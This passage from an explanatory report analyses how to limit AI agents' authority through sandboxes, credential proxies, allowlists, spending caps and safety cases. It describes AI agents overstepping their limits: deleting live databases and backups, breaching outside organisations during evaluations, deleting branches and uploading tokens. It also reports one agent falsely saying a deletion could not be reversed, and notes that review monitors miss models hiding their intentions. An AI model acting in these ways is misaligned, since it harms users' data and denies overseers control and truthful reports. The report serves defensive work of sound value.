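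Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of automatic mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Anthropic also recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes. If many users do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions than in automatic ones, even if manual approval prevents some of them.

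The figures on output have a similar weakness. At business customers that had adopted automatic mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Busy or experienced programmers may have been quicker to adopt it, and they would probably have submitted more anyway. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is evidence that people have less to approve, but weaker evidence that they get more useful work done.

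Figures on blocked actions come closer to measuring how much a restriction disrupts work. At Gusto, about 10% of one team's sessions included at least one refusal by the classifier. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier for Cursor, another coding agent, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews in production, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some corporate customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The 40% and 4% figures aren't directly comparable, because lists of approved commands and a sandbox handle most actions before they reach the classifier. Neither company reports how many of the blocked actions were legitimate, so these figures don't show how much work was lost.

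### Removing tools but leaving the shell

Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use automatic mode but forbid the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. The ban blocks the usual deletion commands, but an agent can still delete the folder if it can write a short program to do so.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, examined how far this problem extends in one coding session. A commercial coding agent listed all 143 tools available to it. It could see 43 at the start and had to search for the other 100. The agent then sorted the tools into ten classes by effect. For each class, Takashita worked out what would happen if someone removed every tool with that effect except the shell.

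| Effect class | Tools removed | Still reachable through the shell |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the sandbox | 5 | Yes |
| Start a process | 3 | Yes |
| Reach the network | 6 | Yes |
| Change the code repository | 7 | Yes |
| Read secrets stored in the environment | 0 | Yes |
| Change an outside service | 40 | No |
| Publish something | 10 | No |
| Reach a person | 11 | No |
| Start another agent | 6 | No |
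| Act at a future time | 5 | No |

With only the shell, the agent could still have produced five of the ten effects. For instance, it could still have changed the repository without the seven other tools capable of doing so. It could not have produced the other five effects because the shell lacked the necessary credentials, such as an identity for sending messages. Removing only the shell would have eliminated just one effect, reading secrets, because other tools could produce the remaining nine.

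This inventory covers one session, and the agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions. Nobody tested whether each effect was possible. The inventory also does not account for the software that ran the agent, which could block individual calls. The split between the two groups might differ in another session, but any shell that can run ordinary programs will duplicate many of the agent's other tools.

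Takashita found a related weakness in the safety test for a trading application. The test searched one file for forbidden names, such as `place_order`, to confirm that the application's AI component could not trade. No function in the program had that name, and the functions that did place trades, `_place` and `sell_qty`, were not on the list. When Takashita planted eight forbidden routes in a copy of the program, the name search found two, while software that traced which functions could call which others found all eight. Takashita both wrote that software and chose the routes, so the comparison favoured it. On a second application, the software at first found only 3 of the 11 functions that could reach a dangerous operation, because it did not recognise some kinds of call.

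In the coding session, withholding credentials was more dependable than removing tools by name, but it works only while the shell cannot access the credentials. The shell could read secrets stored in its environment and connect to the network. If a developer left a mail password or a GitHub token in that environment, the agent could probably send messages or change outside services without the removed tools.

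## Sandboxes and what incident reports show about them

A sandbox can stop the shell from reading a mail password even if a copy is stored elsewhere on the machine. Its limits also apply to every program the shell starts, so it can stop actions that a list of forbidden commands would miss.

Anthropic and OpenAI document the sandboxes for their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in some detail. The documentation explains how the developers intend each layer to work, but it is weaker evidence of how well the layers work in practice. Incident reports provide some of the missing evidence.

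### Separating the agent from the machine

A program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. In the lightest sandboxes, the operating system blocks some of these requests. Claude Code and Codex both use this kind of sandbox on a developer's own computer. If the office assistant's shell starts a Python script, the script has no more access than the shell.

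A container gives a program its own view of the files, running processes and network. An assistant in a container would not see the accounting software running on the same computer. But the container shares the computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host computer. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes gVisor, which strengthens a container by handling most of the program's kernel requests before they reach the shared kernel.

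Stronger isolation can slow an agent down, depending on its work. gVisor barely slows pure calculation and makes simple kernel requests take about twice as long, but it can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. Anthropic rates the isolation of both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly, and cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer.

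The right choice also depends on who supervises the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code uses the lighter sandbox partly because most of its users are programmers who can judge a shell command. Claude Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine because it does general office work for people who often can't judge them. The office assistant's users are more like Cowork's.

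Process isolation alone prevents few of the harms a firm cares about, and what the firm leaves out of the sandbox matters more. If the virtual machine contained all the firm's files and had an open internet connection, the assistant could still delete the files or send them to a stranger.

### Choosing which files the agent can touch

By default, shell commands in Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started the agent and its subfolders, but they can read almost the whole computer, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes similar defaults for Codex. These settings protect most files from damage but not from disclosure. If the office assistant started in the invoices folder, its shell commands could not change the payroll file but could read it unless someone had blocked access.

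An agent in a container or virtual machine sees only the folders that someone shares with it. The firm could give the assistant a read-only copy of the invoices and an empty folder for drafts. The assistant then could not change or delete an invoice through its shell or file tools. It could still read a password that someone had left among the invoices, so Anthropic advises removing files that hold credentials before sharing a folder.

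Some settings fall between read-only and full access. One stores the agent's changes in a separate layer, where a person can inspect them and then apply or discard them. Cowork can also let the agent read and write files but not delete them, though an agent that can overwrite a file can presumably still destroy its contents.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file tools and any outside tools the user connects run directly on the computer, under separate permission rules. Anthropic therefore tells users to put the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary when it works unattended with no approval prompts. Even then, a tool that acts through an outside service can still do whatever that service allows, so sandboxing the office assistant's shell does not limit its payment tool.

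### Controlling the network from outside

In Anthropic's example of a hardened container, the agent has no direct network connection. Its requests go to a proxy, a program outside the container that forwards them only to destinations on an allowlist. Code inside the container cannot edit the list. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also uses a proxy outside the sandbox, which normally prompts the user before allowing a new destination.

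Codex's commands have no network access by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version installs the software a project needs while online, then runs the agent offline unless the user enables internet access. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026).

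The file and network layers depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could give itself a network connection.

If the office assistant's allowlist contains only the bank and the firm's mail server, its sandboxed programs cannot upload bank statements to a stranger's website. The programs might still email the statements through the mail server, which is another instance of the confinement problem. Since an incident with one of its own products, Anthropic has treated each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that destination, rather than merely as a safe destination. A firm therefore has to consider what the agent could do there as well as whether it trusts the owner.

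### Keeping credentials out of reach

The proxy can also hold passwords and keys. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding the request. The agent never sees the key and so can't reveal it. Codex's cloud version instead makes secrets available during set-up and removes them before the agent starts.

Hiding a key from an agent does not limit what the agent can do with it. If the proxy attached the firm's bank credentials to every request, the assistant could pay anyone without knowing the password. The proxy therefore also has to check each request. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, for example, a proxy checks details such as which branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) the agent is trying to change before it attaches the user's GitHub credentials. A similar proxy for the office assistant might allow only payments of up to $500 to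 known suppliers. It would block other payments even if the assistant wrote its own program to contact the bank.

With all four layers in place, the assistant could still overpay a known supplier or email the wrong customer. It would also send the contents of the documents it reads to the company that runs its language model. Anthropic notes that sandboxing Claude Code does not change this.

### Effect on permission prompts

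An agent needs less supervision when a sandbox limits what its commands can affect. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The announcement doesn't give the number of users, the kinds of work they did, or the number of tasks the sandbox prevented.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have required a person's approval. At that rate, a task with 500 actions would still interrupt the user 36 times.

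OpenAI now lets a second agent review those requests. In the snapshot, it approved 713 and refused 7. The working agent found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Automatic review nearly eliminates the interruptions, but each approval is an exception to the sandbox, and the safety of that exception depends on the reviewer's judgement. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial examples of an agent going too far. It never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions.

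### Failed commands and configuration work

Programmers constantly download other people's code, so blocking an agent's network connection interrupts its work. Package installers fail, as do Git commands that contact an online repository, unless someone approves the connection or installs everything beforehand. Some common tools, including Docker, which runs containers, don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so the user has to let them run outside it. Others work only after someone gives them access to particular folders or websites in the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for this reason.

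A sandbox can also be hard to build. Wiesen writes that OpenAI considered and rejected three existing Windows features for Codex. One suited only applications whose needs are known in advance. Another created a separate temporary desktop, but Codex had to work with the developer's own files and tools. The third would have left the project folder less protected from other programs. OpenAI's first prototype could not reliably enforce its network limits, so the company replaced it with a version that uses two extra user accounts and its own firewall rules, and that needs an administrator's permission to install.

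Isolation can interfere with other safeguards too. Security software on a company's computers could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. In Cowork's first version, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine but kept running the agent's commands inside it.

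Developers have to decide what happens when the sandbox fails to start. Claude Code fails open by default, displaying a warning and running commands without the sandbox so that people can keep working. An administrator can make it stop instead.

Users may respond to the friction by removing some or all of the protection. Trębacz and colleagues report that some switch Codex to full access, and that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the main challenge as finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its task, but gives no data on how much work is lost at each level of strictness.

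### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which makes tools for writing and running programs. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable.

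The agent had more authority than it needed, because it could delete live data while its user wanted no changes at all. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which the software did not enforce. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent working on the application could have deleted only the development data. Running the agent in a virtual machine would probably not have helped, because the agent already had a working connection to the live database.

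The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried it and it worked. The saved state made the deletion reversible, but a user who believed the agent might have given up or started rebuilding the records by hand. People need to know in advance, from a source other than the agent, what they can restore.

### Assumed boundaries in 2026

According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that should have given them access only to test systems. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with internet access, where their instructions were expected to keep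 them within bounds.

Anthropic briefly describes less dramatic cases from its internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three cases to agents taking more initiative than their users intended.

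With hindsight, it is possible to name a restriction that would probably have excluded each outcome. Most would also have blocked something useful.

| Incident | Restriction, chosen in hindsight | Useful work it would also block |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted live data | Access to a development database only | Repairs to live data |
| OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face | No connection from the evaluation to outside systems | Tests that need online services |
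| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | No connection from the evaluations to outside systems | Tests that need online services |
| Agents with internet access took unsanctioned actions | A short allowlist, which would exclude actions on other sites | Tests of how agents behave on the open internet |
| An agent deleted shared branches | A proxy that accepts changes only to the agent's own branch | A clean-up of old branches that the user wants |
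| An agent uploaded a GitHub token | A proxy that keeps the token outside the sandbox | Commands that need the token itself |
| An agent tried to change a live database | No credentials for the live database | Changes that the user wants |

Finding a restriction that would have prevented a known incident is easier than choosing restrictions beforehand. Nobody reran these events with the restriction in place, and an agent might have caused similar harm another way. A fairer test is whether a careful operator would have chosen the restriction without knowing about the incident. Separating development data from live data passes this test because it is ordinary practice in software development. The misconfigured evaluations raise a different problem, since the people running them apparently believed that a boundary was already in place.

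Operators can check such beliefs before starting an agent. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under Codex's sandbox, so a user can see whether the program can reach a file or website that should be off limits. This check covers only the routes someone thinks to try, but it could reveal a missing restriction before an agent does.

Incidents can also show which components deserve the most scrutiny. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products held, while the parts it built around that software had flaws. The standard software has survived years of attacks on other systems that use it. This is one company's account of its own products, so other developers may find weaknesses elsewhere.

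In one of Anthropic's security exercises, an employee unknowingly gave Claude harmful instructions, and Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 attempts. The request seemed to come from the user, so nothing obvious would have triggered the model's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the data theft.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

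Incident reports seldom include the number of sandboxes in use, because a boundary that holds usually produces nothing more than an error message. Without that number, readers can't calculate a failure rate. Ten publicly known failures in a year would be a rate of one in 1,000 if agents ran in 10,000 sandboxes, but one in a million if they ran in 10 million. Reports can also miss failures, since companies may keep them private and some leaks leave no sign.

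Internal logs could supply part of the missing information. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often Codex's network sandbox blocks a request or prompts the user. But not every block or prompt prevents harm. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing agent approved 99% of the requests to leave the sandbox, which suggests that most were harmless. Real examples of dangerous attempts are much harder to collect, because an agent has to make one during actual work and someone has to notice and record it. Anthropic had only 52 such examples for testing its automatic mode.

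The report on the UK test does give the number of runs, and 8% of them contained unsanctioned actions. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 14%. But the rate is specific to the tasks and models the institute chose, and an unsanctioned action need not cause harm. The agents also had internet access from the start, so the rate does not measure how often a network sandbox fails.

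## Estimating the risk removed and the usefulness lost

A firm can limit its worst loss without knowing how often its agent fails. If the office assistant may issue up to 20 refunds a day of up to $50 each, the firm can lose at most $1,000 a day through refunds. It is harder to show how much these limits lower the firm's expected loss, because that depends on how often the assistant would have issued bad refunds without them.

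### Caps on the worst case

A cap works only if the software counts correctly. If five copies of the assistant each keep their own count, together they can refund $5,000 a day. If the count restarts with every session, an attacker who can keep opening sessions faces no daily limit. Two copies might also both read a count of 19 refunds and each issue a twentieth. Muruaga's scheme avoids this by updating the count before each action runs. In one of his tests, an agent with a budget of two transfers attempted three, and the software blocked the third.

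A daily cap also doesn't limit the total loss, which can keep growing until someone stops the agent. If the firm takes three days to notice that someone has hijacked the assistant, it can lose $3,000 through refunds, or $30,000 if it takes 30 days. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, proposes running drills to measure the time between the start of an incident and its containment.

The cap does not limit harm from other routes, such as a misdirected email. Huang and Zhou therefore recommend nesting several kinds of limit, including sandboxes, limits on how often an agent can call outside services, and spending caps.

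### An example with invented numbers

Expected loss requires rates. Suppose that the office assistant makes the following errors in every 1,000 tasks. All of the numbers are invented.

| Error | Expected number | Cost of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| File error | 5 | $100 | $500 |
| Wrong message | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wrong payment | 0.1 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | | | $6,500 |

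The firm now removes the assistant's ability to pay. Let *p* be the chance that this boundary fails when the firm needs it, which means when the assistant would otherwise have made a wrong payment. The remaining expected loss is

$1,500 + $5,000*p*.

The firm expects to lose $1,600 per 1,000 tasks if the boundary has a 2% chance of failing, and $2,500 if the chance is 20%. These are cuts of 75% and 62%. Even a fairly unreliable boundary helps a lot here, because payments account for most of the loss. A perfect boundary would cut the loss by only 77%, since the file errors and wrong messages would continue.

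The chance that a boundary fails when it is needed can differ greatly from the share of time it is down. If a faulty setting leaves payments open on 2% of days, about 2% of mistakes made at random times will get through, but an attacker who can try every day will eventually get through.

The result also depends heavily on the rate of wrong payments, which is the number the firm is least likely to know. The assumed rate of 0.1 per 1,000 tasks means one wrong payment in every 10,000 tasks. If the restriction has a 2% chance of failing, removing payments saves only $980 per 1,000 tasks when the true rate is one in 50,000, but $24,500 when it is one in 2,000.

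### The cost of refused tasks

Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 tasks need a payment, and the restricted assistant has to refuse them. The restriction pays for itself only while the average refused task is worth less than

$5,000(1 − *p*) / 60.

This is about $82 if the chance of failure is 2%, and $67 if it is 20%. Benchmarks can't show whether real tasks fall below these values, because their utility scores give every refused task the same weight.

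A refused task costs the firm less if someone else can do it. If a clerk earning $30 an hour can pay the invoice in five minutes, the refusal costs only $2.50 in wages, and the restriction is cheap. But the clerk will sometimes pay the wrong account too, and the firm has to subtract those losses from what the restriction saves. If refusing the task means missing a deadline with a $200 penalty, the firm would do better to let the assistant pay.

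A cap can preserve more of the useful work than removing the tool. Suppose the firm caps the loss from any wrong payment at $500, and 10 of the 60 tasks need more than the cap allows. If the cap has a 2% chance of failing, wrong payments cost at most $149 (0.1 × (0.98 × $500 + 0.02 × $50,000)) per 1,000 tasks. The firm saves at least $4,851, almost as much as the $4,900 from removing payments altogether, and refuses 50 fewer tasks. The cap is worth having if the average refused task is worth less than about $485.

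Restrictions can also cause errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's account of a year of using agents inside one organisation, in which agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. If the firm hid its invoices along with the payment tool, and wrong messages rose from one to three per 1,000 tasks, the extra messages would cost $2,000 and reduce the saving from $4,900 to $2,900. The break-even value of a refused task would fall from $82 to $48.

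### Second routes and shared causes of failure

The gain shrinks or disappears if the assistant has another way to pay that nobody noticed, such as a shell command that reaches the bank's website. If every wrong payment goes out that way, *p* is 1 and the expected loss returns to $6,500. The firm is then worse off than before the restriction, because it has also refused 60 legitimate tasks. If half of the wrong payments go out that way, the saving falls to $2,500 and the break-even value to about $42.

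The firm might not learn for a long time whether the boundary worked. It would see refused tasks every day, but a wrong payment only once in 10,000 tasks, so its records would look much the same either way.

A second layer of protection can block a missed route. Suppose the firm also puts the shell in a sandbox that can't connect to the bank. If each layer fails 2% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). But if half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as one settings file that controls both, they fail together about 1% of the time, which is 25 times as often.

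*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that deleted a live database and then its backup. The operator thought of the backup as separate protection, but the same credential let the agent delete both. This is one organisation's account of its own accident, so it shows that such a failure can happen, but not how common it is. The remedy is to keep the means of recovery out of reach of whatever might do the damage, in this case by protecting the backup with a credential the agent doesn't have.

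### Bounding and screening at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have worked on the same problem of shared causes. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017; still the latest edition listed by the NRC in August 2026) warns analysts that similar components may fail together in an earthquake. It also says that if an accident requires several people to make mistakes, analysts should not put the combined probability below one in 100,000 without a detailed study of how the mistakes depend on each other. Three reviewers who each miss 1% of bad payments would all miss the same one only once in a million times if their mistakes were independent. They could easily miss it together if they all read the same misleading summary.

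Uncertainty shared between estimates can have a similar effect. Drouin and colleagues explain that when analysts use the same data to estimate several probabilities, an error in the data affects all of them. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that the firm's two layers each fail 0.5% of the time, and a one-in-ten chance that they each fail 15.5% of the time. Each layer then fails 2% of the time on average. Even if the layers have no shared cause of failure, the chance that both fail averages 0.24%, about six times the 0.04% found by multiplying the two averages.

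For hazards that a risk model omits, the most cautious of the several levels of analysis in the guidance is a bounding analysis, which must assume the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood. For human error, it assumes that the person always makes the mistake. The refund cap allows this kind of calculation. If the assistant wastes the full $1,000 on each of 250 working days, the firm loses $250,000 a year. If the firm can tolerate that loss, it doesn't need to estimate any rates. If it can't, it could assume ten bad days a year and a loss of $10,000, but it would then need evidence that ten is a pessimistic estimate.

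Analysts can also screen out a hazard, or leave it out of the model, because it is impossible or contributes very little to the risk. For example, an avalanche is impossible at a desert site. Similarly, the assistant can't make a payment if it has no route to any payment system, but this takes more work to establish. When analysts drop accident sequences because they are small, Drouin and colleagues want each to contribute less than 1% of a hazard's total risk of core damage, and all of them together less than 5%. The combined limit stops anyone from dividing a large risk into pieces small enough to ignore. A firm needs a similar check on its caps, since 30 routes with a limit of $1,000 a day each add up to $30,000 a day.

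Restricting an agent most closely resembles what the guidance calls redefining the application. If a plant's model doesn't cover fires, the operator can limit a proposed change so that it doesn't affect any fire protection equipment. The change then leaves the fire risk as it was, so nobody has to calculate it. Similarly, a firm that can't estimate how often its assistant would make wrong payments can block it from making payments.

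This reasoning holds only while the limit stays in place. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a plant whose operators dismiss the risk from tornadoes because it has barriers against flying debris, and then temporarily move a barrier for other work. A programmer who turns off a sandbox for an afternoon to install software likewise removes the protection that the reasoning depends on.

### Inability and control arguments

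Some AI developers and researchers want to use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, to justify deploying an AI system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to argue that a system can't cause a given harm. One is an inability argument, that the system couldn't cause the harm even with every restriction removed. The other is a control argument, that the restrictions prevent the harm. The paper compares the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An infant can't steal it under any circumstances, while an adult robber can't steal it from jail.

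Removing an agent's permissions supports a control argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a template for one, in which the developer claims that the system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it, that nobody will modify the system to remove those restrictions, and that nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). For the office assistant, the firm would have to show that the assistant has no way to make a payment and that staff will not give it the bank password.

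An inability argument, which claims that an AI system isn't capable of causing an unacceptable outcome, usually depends on listing the ways it might cause one. A team of testers makes the list and designs safer tasks that require the same skills. The developers then train the system on those tasks and check that it still can't do them. Because the testers will miss some dangers, Clymer and colleagues ask for a margin of safety, meaning that the system should fail at much easier tasks too. They give control arguments the same structure, except that the restrictions stay on and the testers look for ways around them, so it's still uncertain whether the testers have found every way around them.

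Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them and later ones would need other arguments. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could reasonably argue that they lacked the skill to break into a company. The argument for using such agents needs another basis, such as restrictions or evidence of how they behave.

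Clymer and colleagues also recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" that argues against the developer's safety case, because reviewers may not notice what an argument leaves out. A small firm could do something similar by asking a tester to make a payment using the restricted assistant and a dummy bank account. If the tester succeeds, the firm has found a second route; otherwise, it has some evidence that the boundary works, but not enough to put the chance of failure at 2%.

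### Measures of blast radius

Engineers often call the damage that one failure can do its "blast radius". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines the term as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision. An agent that needs approval for each payment therefore has a smaller blast radius than one with standing permission to pay, provided that the approver checks each request carefully.

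The damage budget in Muruaga's scheme could cap how much money an agent pays out. If each $50 refund used up 0.05 of a budget of 1, the agent would have to stop after 20 refunds, or $1,000. Scoring different kinds of harm is harder, because someone has to decide how many bad refunds are as serious as one leaked contract. Even if delegation never enlarges the blast radius, the firm could have given the first agent far too large a budget.

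Parisel's distances within an organisation give another measure. An agent's direct radius is the greatest distance between any two actions it can take itself, and its effective radius also includes the actions of agents it can influence. In Parisel's example, one agent has a direct radius of about 0.055 and an effective radius of 0.219. Neither radius measures the size of a loss. An agent with only one possible action has a direct radius of zero, even if that action lets it pay any amount to anyone.

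*SoK* proposes counting the fewest steps between untrusted input and a privileged action, with more steps indicating more barriers. By default, every step counts the same, so a trivial extra step raises the score as much as a strong check. Measures like this can help a firm find excessive authority, but the firm must add likelihoods and costs before it can use them to calculate expected loss.

### Attack success rates and real losses

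The best-known numbers about restricted agents are attack success rates. The expected loss from attacks is the success rate multiplied by the number of attacks and the average cost of a successful attack. Progent lowered the success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' main test. Suppose a successful attack costs $10,000. If one task in 10,000 is attacked, the expected loss per 1,000 tasks falls from $399 to $10. If one task in 100 is attacked, it falls from $39,900 to $1,000. The percentage reduction is the same in both cases, but a firm would accept far more refused tasks to save $38,900 than to save $389.

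Even in percentage terms, rules can reduce losses by more or less than they reduce the success rate of attacks. Muruaga tested his rules on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 544 attempts to steal data and 510 attempts to do direct harm. Without the rules, his test counted every attack as a success. The rules stopped all the data theft, but 60.4% of the direct-harm attacks still succeeded, so the overall success rate fell by 71%. The rules would prevent 95% of losses if each theft caused ten times the loss of a direct-harm attack, but only 45% if the ratio were reversed.

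Attackers can also try more than once. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *SoK* therefore suggests running each test several times and counting the defense as having failed if the attack succeeds in any run. It also defines a measure of the money an attacker can be expected to cost a firm over a fixed period. This is closer to what a firm needs, but it covers only costs such as computing, storage and calls to outside services, so it would leave out a fraudulent payment.

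A firm can estimate how often its agent makes mistakes without predicting each one, just as an insurer can estimate the number of car accidents next year. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another survey with the same short title, argue that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and deletes the computer's root directory if the program ever stops. No algorithm can predict, for every program, whether it will stop, so none can predict, for every such agent, whether it will attempt the deletion. The proof is sound, but it doesn't rule out estimating how often an agent makes mistakes, and software that blocks the deletion makes the prediction unnecessary.

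Such estimates need a lot of data when the costly errors are rare. If an unrestricted assistant makes an average of one wrong payment per 10,000 tasks, it has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without one. A firm that removes payments and then sees no wrong payments in 10,000 tasks has learned little. At the old error rate, the chance of seeing no wrong payments would fall to 5% only after about 30,000 tasks.

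Muruaga acknowledges that his benchmarks are all synthetic and that he has no data from deployed agents. The other experiments on restricted agents measure attacks, errors and completed tasks, not the losses a real firm avoided. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with automatic mode uses real sessions, but only flagged ones, so it can't give a rate of harm. A firm could learn faster by recording every payment its software blocks and having someone judge which ones would have been wrong. It could then estimate the loss prevented and the legitimate work refused, although the record would miss payments sent by a route the firm hadn't noticed.
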